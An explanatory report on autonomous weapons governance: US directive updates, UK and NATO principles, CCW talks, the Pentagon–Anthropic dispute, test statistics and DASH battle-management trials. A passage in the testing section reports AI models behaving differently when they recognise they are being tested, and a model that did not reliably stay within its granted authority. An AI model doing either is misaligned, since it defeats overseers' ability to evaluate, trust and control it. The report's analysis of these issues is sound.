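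In June the president's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for a new review every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September, and says the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

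The memorandum gives only general guidance on what the new directive should contain. The update must respect the chain of command and fit a policy of adopting AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop could satisfy that definition by watching and stepping in. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum, so the Pentagon could keep the 2023 standard or replace it with one that supervision alone would meet.

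An annual review would help keep the directive current with the technology. It would also make the rules less settled for allies who operate alongside US forces and for companies that take many years to design weapons.

Two other provisions concern evidence. The Pentagon and the intelligence chiefs had 120 days, until 3 October, to send the White House standard methods for testing and validating AI. A separate plan for more computing power should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

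No updated directive had become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the latest available to outsiders. Vincent's 2 December article on the Pentagon's latest orders for autonomous warfare mentioned no new version. The Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to conduct operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Only the Senate draft contains the provision, and the final law may drop it. A command that both runs and tests autonomous weapons could field useful ones sooner, but its testers would be judging equipment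 that their own commander wanted to field.

The Pentagon does not intend to wait for the bill. According to a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained, if no legislation comes, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" to the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth has announced. The directive applies to every part of the department, so the new command's weapons would still need senior review unless they were exempt. Pressure on reviewers will probably still grow. The Army, for example, wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028.

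### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It covers military AI in general, so it would apply to target-ranking software as well as to weapons. JSP 936 implements principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which calls for clear human responsibility and defined means of human control throughout a system's life. The 2022 policy also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". British officials have said this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand.

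The British position is formally stricter than the American one, because it declares a kind of weapon unacceptable. But the difference may be small in practice. If setting the limits in advance counts as human involvement, the ban covers few weapons that a commander would want to launch.

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. Its members have committed to developing and using AI lawfully, with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and with clear human responsibility. They also want people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this wording follows the AI principles the Pentagon adopted a year earlier, which Directive 3000.09 also includes. But NATO has no equivalent of the American senior review, and each ally decides for itself whether its weapons comply.

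### The review conference in Geneva

The states that belong to the CCW, the UN-backed weapons convention, had a group of experts draft possible rules. The group's 2024 and 2025 drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" matters to the United States, which has long preferred "judgment" alone. A commander can exercise judgment before launch and then have no way of influencing the weapon, whereas "control" suggests that people can still affect what it does or at least limit it reliably. By November 2026 the experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

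The CCW's review conference met from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks, according to a Guardian account relayed by the Ukrainian site LB.ua in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

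Some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, called it "watered-down".

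Both descriptions are fair. States had never agreed to draw up an instrument on these weapons, and until at least 2028 the agreement will not stop anyone from using them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier. The Assembly votes by majority, so those states could begin treaty talks outside the CCW, as the governments that banned anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. They would probably have to do so without the United States or Russia.

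### One drone under six standards

The earlier example of the drone that destroyed the ambulance can show what the differences in wording mean. In the first version, the drone's orders are unchanged, so it may attack any armoured vehicle in its zone for 90 minutes. In the second, the commander also lets it attack people who carry rifles. The table gives a plain reading of each standard, not an official ruling.

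| Standard | Armoured vehicles only | Armed people as well |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Permitted after two senior approvals or a waiver. | Permitted, but the new type of target probably requires a new review. |
| British policy | Permitted if the zone, the time limit and the choice of targets amount to enough human involvement. | The same test, which would be harder to pass near civilians. |
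| NATO principles | Permitted if the use is lawful, people are clearly responsible and someone can deactivate the drone. | The same principles apply. |
| CCW expert drafts up to 2025 | Permitted if it can comply with the law of war, within limits on targets, area and duration. No state is bound. | No general ban. |
| Red Cross proposal | Permitted under strict limits if its effects are predictable enough. | Prohibited. |
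| Stop Killer Robots proposal | Restricted, and prohibited if people cannot meaningfully control it. | Prohibited. |

The standards give a clear yes or no mainly in the last column. For vehicles, much depends on where the drone flies. Nearly all of the standards could permit it in an empty desert. The Red Cross would want it grounded over a town with a hospital, because its proposals include confining such weapons to places without civilians. The American reviewers would also have to consider the danger to civilians, but they might approve the weapon and leave the choice of zone to the commander.

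Jamming causes a different problem because nobody can deactivate the drone once it has lost its link. This is hard to reconcile with the NATO principles and the matching American one. The manufacturer could answer that the drone shuts itself down at the edge of its zone or after 90 minutes. That limits the damage it can do, but it would not have protected an ambulance in the middle of the zone.

The Pentagon's reviewers could treat the software's errors in identifying vans at dusk as a known risk and restrict the drone to daylight. It is less clear whether these errors make the drone "unpredictable" in the Red Cross's sense, because a commander who knows the error rate can predict roughly how many vans the drone will attack but not which ones.

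The ban covers targeting people but not armoured vehicles, even though a strike on a vehicle kills its crew, because of what sensors can establish. A working personnel carrier is a military object for as long as it looks like one. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or want to surrender, but they may look much like soldiers who are still fighting.

### A fixed limit, or judgment that varies

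Supporters of a treaty want some uses to be unlawful in all circumstances. They point out that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The Red Cross thinks this makes it hard to limit the weapon's effects and so to protect civilians. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. The rule on proportionality, for example, requires an attacker to compare the military gain from an attack with the expected civilian harm. A commander who opens a zone for 90 minutes has to make that comparison for every possible strike at once, before anyone knows who will be near the target.

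They also distrust vague wording. A government that promises "appropriate" judgment decides for itself what is appropriate, so its officials can approve almost any arrangement. A ban on weapons that target people would give other governments, and the military's own lawyers, a definite rule to cite. The UN human rights office adds that without a prohibition such weapons could increasingly reach armed groups and criminals, who will not submit them to senior review.

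The United States replies that the law of war already covers these weapons. It told the CCW group in 2018 that what matters is whether a machine carries out its users' intentions, and that autonomy can reduce civilian casualties. A missile that recognises its target and aborts if it does not find it may be safer than an artillery shell, which lands wherever the gunner aimed it. On this view, a rule that always required a certain kind of human control could oblige a force to use the cruder weapon, and could also disable the force's defences. In the example of the 30 drones, 20 would have got through if a single operator had had to approve every engagement.

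That last point is a strong argument against requiring approval of every shot. It is a weaker one against the proposals from the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots, which would restrict a battery that shoots down drones and missiles without necessarily banning it. Their proposed ban on targeting people would mostly affect attacks on infantry. Armies have a military interest in automating those attacks, particularly where jamming stops operators from flying drones by hand, so the ban would make it harder for a country to hold off a larger army. Ukraine is in that position, and it was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a protocol.

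Enforcement is the harder problem for a treaty. Inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone needs human approval to attack, and an army could change that setting in minutes. If one side cheats, the side that obeys may lose the battle. Supporters of a treaty can cite the ban on blinding laser weapons, which CCW states adopted in 1995 even though it was also hard to verify. But few armies thought they needed blinding lasers to win a war, while several now think they need autonomous drones.

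A treaty could combine the two approaches by banning a few uses outright and leaving the rest to judgment in context, which is close to what the Red Cross proposes. The conference's president said that the next two years of talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The United States could accept much of the regulation as a description of what its directive already requires, but it has so far refused to let a treaty set the prohibitions.

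### Whether a supplier may set limits

Companies are also trying to set limits. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first developer to deploy frontier AI models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It would not let customers use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that its suppliers accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every other restriction but kept those two, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

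Hegseth responded in March 2026 by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another model without restricting what other companies may use.

The Pentagon argues that commanders have to know that a tool will do a lawful task when they need it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the government, says the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove the officials who decide how to fight, but have no say over a company's terms of use. If every supplier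 set its own limits, an officer planning an operation with ten software products might have to comply with ten different policies on the use of force.

Anthropic argues that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a human involved. A supplier may well know its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. The company also contends that the Pentagon punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety and denied it proper notice and a chance to respond. It says the Pentagon used a law aimed at hostile foreign actors against an American firm that had been open about its restrictions.

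If Anthropic is right about reliability, a fully autonomous weapon that relied on Claude ought to fail the directive's review before fielding, whatever the contract allowed. The company's limit would then matter mainly if the Pentagon waived the review or relaxed the directive. US law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons, and the directive is a policy that the department can rewrite, so "all lawful uses" is a looser limit than the current directive. From the Pentagon's perspective, this is appropriate because the government can change its own rules without asking a supplier.

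The June memorandum turns the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

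Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside a parallel designation because the statute concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic had only enforced its contract terms in good faith. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of the company.

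On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two to one. The law at issue covers any person who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic did so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives were irrelevant. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk. The ruling concerns procurement law and does not settle whether a machine should be allowed to choose targets.

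Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands for now. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

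## Why delegation needs experiments as well as tests

Anthropic's argument and the US directive both depend on evidence of how reliable a machine is. Testers can supply much of that evidence by checking the machine against written requirements. They have more difficulty establishing whether a crew should approve every shot, supervise and veto shots, or only set limits beforehand. Crews have to try these alternatives before anyone can know which is right.

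### The question behind each kind of trial

Suppose an army takes a newly bought anti-drone battery to a firing range. What the army can learn there depends on the question it sets out to answer.

| Event | Question | With the drone-defence battery |
|---|---|---|
| Test and evaluation | Does the system meet its stated requirements? | Testers fly 200 drones at it and check whether it labels at least 95 per cent of them correctly. |
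| Experimentation | What happens if people and machines divide the work differently? | Crews fight off the same attacks under different approval rules, and researchers compare the results. |
| Exercise | Can the unit do its job? | A battalion defends an airfield for a week and practises its procedures. |
| Demonstration | Can the prototype do what its builders designed it to do? | The manufacturer shoots down five drones in front of visiting officers. |

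Kass, writing for professional testers in *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008), says that testers measure how far a design has succeeded, while experimenters deliberately change something to discover its effects. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise states that experiments are not meant to confirm specifications. It suggests objectives that begin with "Explore" and allows the criteria for success to change during the experiment. In an acceptance test, changing the criteria this way would excuse the manufacturer from meeting the original ones.

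Sources differ on whether demonstrations count as experiments. *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, guidance from DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, distinguishes demonstrations from experiments, which use prototypes to test hypotheses. A tutorial from I/ITSEC, a military training and simulation conference, classifies demonstrations as a type of experiment.

One event can serve several purposes, but those purposes conflict. According to ALSA, a US military centre that publishes procedures for all the services, American units have traditionally trained separately from research so that commanders and researchers could each tailor events to their own needs. The Army later chose a 2019 exercise and a 2019 experiment for a pilot that combined training with research. Combining them gives researchers real units to study, but a commander wants the crews to improve during the week,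 and that improvement spoils a comparison between Monday's arrangement and Friday's. The enemy may also be too weak to reveal much. The National Academies' *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004) defines a field exercise as one in which one side is actually present and the other may be imaginary.

### Why the specification does not contain the answer

A specification for the battery might require it to label 95 per cent of drones correctly at 5 kilometres and to launch within two seconds of approval. Testers can check both requirements, and can also confirm that the approval button works, that the veto works, and that the automatic mode stays inside its zone. A battery could pass all of these tests without its buyers learning which mode to use. The Patriot had a semi-automatic and an automatic mode in 2003, and checking that each one functioned could not settle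 the choice between them.

The army also cannot work out the answer from separate tests of the crew and the machine. In a simple example, each contact is either hostile or friendly, the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, and an operator working alone is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will both be right in 85.5 per cent of cases, both be wrong in 0.5 per cent, and disagree in the other 14 per cent. The team's accuracy then depends on how they settle the disagreements. An operator who settled every disagreement correctly would make the team 99.5 per cent accurate, one who always deferred to the machine would leave it at 95 per cent, and one who settled every disagreement wrongly would reduce it to 85.5 per cent. If the operator sees only the machine's picture and so repeats all its errors, the team cannot do better than 95 per cent.

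Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* also argues that evaluations of individual teammates do not predict how the team will perform. It adds that a person, unlike a machine, does not generate performance data automatically, so someone has to record it by hand. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that current measures do not account for people and machines working as partners. It also excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so target-ranking software like Maven falls outside its scope.

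The appropriate level of human oversight also depends on the system, the mission and the context, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022). This principle is sensible, but a battery commander cannot use it to work out which level suits a foggy night with police drones in the air.

The US directive partly covers the need for experiments. It counts faulty interaction between people and machines as a type of failure, and it makes the armed services responsible for "experimentation strategies" as well as testing. Before fielding, however, senior reviewers only have to verify that the chosen arrangement allows appropriate human judgment. They do not have to ask whether another arrangement would have produced fewer wrong engagements. The testing methods that the White House ordered in June will have the same gap unless they include experiments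 with different crew roles.

Tests are still necessary after an experiment has found a good arrangement. Suppose an experiment shows that crews do best by approving each shot until contacts arrive faster than one every 20 seconds. The army can then write that threshold into the specification instead of guessing at one, and testers can check that the battery stops requiring approval for each shot when contacts exceed that rate.

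### Too many situations, and an enemy who chooses among them

Even when testers have a clear requirement, they can try only a tiny share of the situations in which the machine must meet it. The guidebook lists factors such as sun angle, rain, vegetation, snow, wildlife, bystanders and enemy actions, and estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations. Just ten factors with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years to test at one per second.

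Testers therefore rely on samples, and an average over a sample can mislead. In an example from Brookings, an operator hears that her machine is 90 per cent accurate, although it fails every time in poor visibility. Its average would be 90 per cent if a tenth of the tests took place in fog and it failed all of those and no others. In a month with fog half the time, its accuracy would fall to 50 per cent.

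A machine can also pass a test for the wrong reason. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that stops at anything of a certain shade of red. It would pass every test with a red stop sign, but it would also stop for a red barn. Testers can find some of these faults by using software to search a simulation for points where the machine's behaviour suddenly changes, then recreating those situations on a real range. The search can miss faults triggered by things the simulation leaves out, such as red barns.

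An enemy looks for a machine's weaknesses, whereas fog occurs regardless of them. A fault that appears in one random situation out of 10,000 may appear in every engagement once an enemy has learnt to cause it, and random testing then gives little indication of the danger. The Department of Defense directive therefore requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers can ask a team of their own soldiers to play the enemy, and such teams do find faults, but they will miss the tricks that only a desperate opponent with six months and different equipment would think of.

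### Software and crews that change

Test results describe one version of the software, so frequent retraining soon makes them out of date. Rerunning the same tests after each update catches faults that someone has already thought to look for, but it may miss new ones.

A system that keeps learning in the field has this problem all the time, which is why the guidebook calls the system's test results a snapshot. In one of the guidebook's examples, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would then have to find out whether it also avoids brown ground it could easily cross. Worse, such a system can gradually overwrite most of its original training, including what it learnt about rare but important situations.

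A weapon's purpose can change even if its software does not. Engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The aircrews who invented this use were also there to carry it out and correct it. An autonomous weapon would have to cope with a new use by itself, and its earlier test results might not cover that use.

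Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that some AI models act differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a model after internal safety tests in which it did not reliably stay within the authority it had been given.

Crews also change how they work. An operator who checked every label in the first week may later approve most of them by habit as automation bias sets in. Units invent shortcuts that designers did not plan, some of them excellent. The team's error rate can double even though the software has not changed, and testers would not have predicted this from a test with new, well-rested and closely watched crews.

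### Rare failures and the rule of three

Some of the worst failures are too rare to turn up in a normal test programme. If a weapon's true failure rate is p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, because a weapon with a higher rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial.

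After 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon fails less than once in 100 trials. To claim less than once in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for less than once in 10,000, about 30,000. If the weapon fails once during testing, the 1-in-1,000 claim requires about 4,700 trials instead of about 3,000.

Those numbers are large, but they provide only modest assurance. At the pace of US strikes three weeks into the Iran war, a system that chose wrongly once in 1,000 times would pick a wrong target every two or three days. It would take about 13,500 clean trials to rule out the rate used earlier to illustrate the Patriot's problem in 2003, one friendly flight in 4,500 mistaken for a missile.

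The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If testers fly the same drone over the same desert 3,000 times in one week, they learn a lot about how it performs there, but they do not show that its failure rate would be below 1 in 1,000 over a town in winter. Simulations can supply the thousands of missing trials at low cost, but the claim then depends on how closely the simulated town resembles a real one.

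Engineers can avoid part of the problem by limiting the damage instead of estimating the rate. The guidebook describes "runtime assurance", in which a simple, predictable program monitors a complicated one and can force it into a safe state. For the battery, the simple program might block any launch outside the approved zone. Testers can check a simple rule much more thoroughly than a neural network, but somebody still has to define what is safe.

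The guidebook recommends testing whatever remains untested after the force has accepted the system. This is realistic, since complete testing beforehand is often impossible. But it means officials approve the weapon on partial evidence, and the first units to use it and the civilians near them bear the risk that the testers could not measure.

### A model experiment

An army with a simulator and 24 two-person crews could run the following hypothetical experiment. The crews defend an airfield against drones. Half of the contacts on their screens are hostile, and the rest are friendly drones, police drones and birds. The researchers vary three things.

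The experiments first vary how much the crew delegates. Under "approval", the machine recommends a shot and waits for the operator to press a button. Under "veto", it fires after ten seconds unless the operator objects. Under "zone", the crew marks out an area beforehand and lists the contacts to spare. The machine then engages every other contact in the area that it labels hostile, and the crew can intervene only by halting all fire.

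The tempo is either one contact every 30 seconds or one every 12. A crew that needs ten seconds for each approval can only just keep up at the faster tempo. At one contact every five seconds, the crew would fall behind, but we can work that out without an experiment.

The researchers plant errors in the machine's labels, at a rate of either one in 50 contacts or one in ten, and know where each error is. The machine sometimes labels a friendly drone as hostile or a hostile drone as a bird. The crew could catch any of these errors by checking a camera or radioing the control tower, if they thought to do so. The crews know that the machine can be wrong but not how often.

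Three levels of delegation, two tempos and two levels of reliability make 12 conditions. Crews that had worked with the less reliable machine would probably distrust the more reliable one, so each crew uses only one machine, with 12 crews assigned to each. Every crew completes all six combinations of delegation and tempo, with 100 contacts in each run. That takes three and a half hours of running time, which fits into two days with breaks.

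The order of the runs can affect the results. Kass gives the example of a two-day trial in which operators use old sensors on the first day and new ones on the second. If they detect more targets on the second day, the improvement may come from the new sensors or from the first day's practice. The researchers therefore use six orders, arranged so that each combination appears in each position equally often.

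Crews also need practice before the recorded runs. Kass writes that the main lesson of most military experiments is that the new equipment was not ready, sometimes because the participants had not learnt to use it. If a crew is still learning where the veto button is, its results cannot show whether a veto works. Each crew therefore has to pass a short proficiency check under all three arrangements before its recorded runs begin.

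| Measure | How the researchers count it | Why they need it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong engagements | Friendly or neutral contacts that the battery fires on, as a share of all such contacts | These are the deaths and losses that critics of delegation fear. |
| Missed threats | Hostile drones that reach the airfield, as a share of all hostile drones | A crew could avoid every wrong engagement by never firing. |
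| Time | Seconds from detection to a shot, or to a decision to hold fire | The slowest decisions matter most, because those drones get through. |
| Errors caught | Planted faults that the crew corrects in time, as a share of all planted faults | A list of approvals does not show whether anyone checked. |
| Reconstruction | Investigators' correct answers about who or what made each decision | Without this, nobody can fairly answer for a mistake. |

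Experimenters would be tempted to leave out the second measure and treat the most cautious crew as the best. The Department of Defense directive guards against this by stating that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

Reconstruction is the least familiar measure. After the runs, two investigators who were not present receive only the records that a battery in service would keep. For a sample of engagements, each investigator separately states who or what selected the target, what the screen displayed at the time, and who could still have stopped the shot. The researchers then check the answers against their film of the runs. If the investigators get 90 per cent right under "approval" and 50 per cent under "zone", the army must improve the logs before it delegates at the "zone" level.

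Each run also includes a 101st contact with a wrong label that no camera or radio call could have exposed. This contact does not count towards the crew's results. It tests whether the investigators blame the operator for an error nobody could have caught, the danger Elish described with her concept of the moral crumple zone.

### How many decisions it takes

Suppose the battery wrongly engages 4 per cent of harmless contacts under one arrangement and 8 per cent under another. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of finding one where none exists. If p and q are the two error rates, each arrangement needs about 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)² decisions. That is about 550 for 4 and 8 per cent, and about 1,860 for 4 and 6 per cent, so halving the difference more than triples the number of decisions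 needed.

Only harmless contacts count towards this figure, since nobody can wrongly engage a hostile drone. Twelve crews with 50 harmless contacts each give 600 per condition, slightly more than the formula requires.

But the formula treats every decision as independent, and decisions by the same crew are not, because some crews make more errors than others. If only 2 per cent of the variation in errors comes from differences between crews, 50 decisions by one crew provide about as much information as 25 independent ones, and the requirement rises from 550 to nearly 1,100. However many decisions that crew made, they would never provide more information than 50 independent ones. An army that wants a firmer answer should therefore recruit more crews instead of keeping the same ones in the simulator for longer.

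The design recovers some of this loss because every crew tries all three levels of delegation. A jumpy crew is likely to be jumpy under each level, so much of the effect cancels out when researchers compare the levels. Different crews used the two machines, so the effect remains when researchers compare the machines, and each group's 3,600 decisions about harmless contacts provide only about as much information as 515 independent ones.

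Reliable machines are the hardest to study because they make so few errors. If one label in 50 is wrong, each crew encounters two planted faults in a run, and 12 crews encounter 24. By the same formula, finding out whether crews catch 50 or 80 per cent of the faults takes about 36 faults under each arrangement, so the researchers would have to combine results from the two tempos. Planting more faults would make the machine unreliable, and the crews would stay suspicious, as the Australian cadets did when half of their labels were wrong.

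The most useful finding might be that the best arrangement changes with the tempo. To test this, researchers must compare two differences, which takes about four times as many decisions as detecting a single difference of the same size. The model experiment reaches that number only if they combine the results from both machines.

Suppose that at the fast tempo "approval" produces 3 per cent wrong engagements and 20 per cent missed threats, while "zone" produces 7 and 2 per cent. No sample size can settle which to use. Someone has to decide how many friendly drones, or police drones over a town, are worth losing to save an airfield. The experiment would at least give that person figures for both kinds of error.

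### The case against waiting

Many officers would call such an experiment a luxury because decision times are shrinking and rivals are not waiting. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) blame the Pentagon's risk-averse culture and separate bureaucracies for slowing the adoption of these systems. Delay also kills people. If a battery in automatic mode would save two soldiers a week, 24 more soldiers would die during a 12-week study, and no inquiry would ever hold the researchers accountable for those deaths.

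The results might not be worth the wait, either. Participants in a simulator don't fear for their lives, they know that someone is watching them, and the enemy they face follows a script. The company may also have replaced the software by the time the report appears.

The model experiment need not cause a long delay. With two simulators and two days per crew, it takes 24 working days, or about five weeks, and much of that could happen while the factory is still building the batteries. If the need is urgent, the army can field the battery at once with narrow operating limits and widen them as results come in. The figure of 24 lives also assumes that automatic mode saves more people than it kills, which the experiment is meant to test. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 happened partly because known problems had been left unsolved.

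Experiments can also speed up adoption. Nurkin and Siegel want soldiers to find the breaking points of their machines through repeated real-world trials, because crews adopt a machine faster once they know when to trust it. They list slow experimentation among the effects of bureaucracy. An experiment may also favour wider delegation. If crews under "veto" caught at least as many errors as crews under "approval" and let fewer drones through, an army that required approval for every shot would have good reason to drop that requirement.

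Critics can fairly call any single experiment artificial. Kass accepts that none can be fully valid, because the control that lets researchers isolate a cause also makes the setting less like war. He recommends a campaign of several experiments with different strengths. Computer simulations can replay the same battle thousands of times, simulators with real crews add human decisions, and field trials add weather, broken equipment and an enemy who improvises. An army could use the simulator to narrow three arrangements to two, then test those two on a range where the opposing team is free to improvise.

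Artificial conditions also distort comparisons less than they distort error rates. If fear doubles the number of mistakes under every arrangement, the simulator will produce the wrong rates but the right ranking. The ranking would change if fear made operators freeze, because a frozen operator stops a battery that needs approval but has no effect on one that does not. Field trials with tired crews and loud explosions can reveal some, but not all, of these effects.

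The criticism is strongest in a long war where both sides change their drones every month, because the enemy's drones may have changed by the time even a five-week study ends. The army can still learn from how it distributes its equipment. If it has enough new batteries for only half of its battalions, it could choose those battalions by lot and have every battalion keep the same records. No battalion would go without batteries for the sake of the study, and the army would soon have a fair wartime comparison of battalions with and without them.

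## What military experiments have found

Published trials of military AI have so far produced much better evidence about speed than about mistakes. The US Air Force has run the most extensive series, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint, companies and Air Force programmers write software for part of the job of a battle manager, who directs aircraft and other forces during an operation. The software supports decisions and does not fire weapons.

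### Planning races in Las Vegas

In DASH 1, held in April 2025, software tools identified which actions towards an object were possible, permissible and desirable, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. American and Canadian battle managers handled one scenario unaided, then similar ones with the tools. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par" with human ones. Henley writes for the public affairs office of the wing that hosts the trials. Because the unaided run came first, some of the improvement may come from practice, as in Kass's example of the old and new sensors.

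In DASH 2, held that summer, the software's task was to choose a weapon for a given target, and teams with the tools competed against teams without them. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people did, again with similar accuracy. In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though Henley adds that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

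Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that leads DASH, told reporters that staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds. But he said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, as The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports. A tired officer could easily approve such a plan because the rest of it looks normal.

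Even the speed gain is uncertain. Breaking Defense calculated from Claude's figures that the software was 400 times faster per plan. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, said it made recommendations 16 times faster. Claude and Ohlund were probably counting different things. The most useful figure for a commander would include the time people need to check the options, which could be long. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At five seconds apiece, one officer would need over eight hours to read 6,000 solutions. In practice, the officer would look only at the few that the software ranked highest.

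The most quoted result comes from DASH 3, in September 2025. Tools from six companies and an Air Force team drafted whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route with its refuelling and jamming support. American, British and Canadian personnel did the same task without the tools. The software took under a minute, and the people took about 19 minutes. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that judges rated 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of the human plans, and that the organisers observed no hallucinations.

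Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and allowed an hour to solve them. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of background material, and many of the people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had reformatted all of the material in advance, which military staff may not have time to do in a war. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

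The comparison also favours the software in a way that Ohlund did not mention, because it sets the best of several tools, at 97 per cent, against the human plans in general, at 48 per cent. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, the best crew's score, the number of plans or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so people introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 per cent therefore does not show that the tools had overcome the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH 2.

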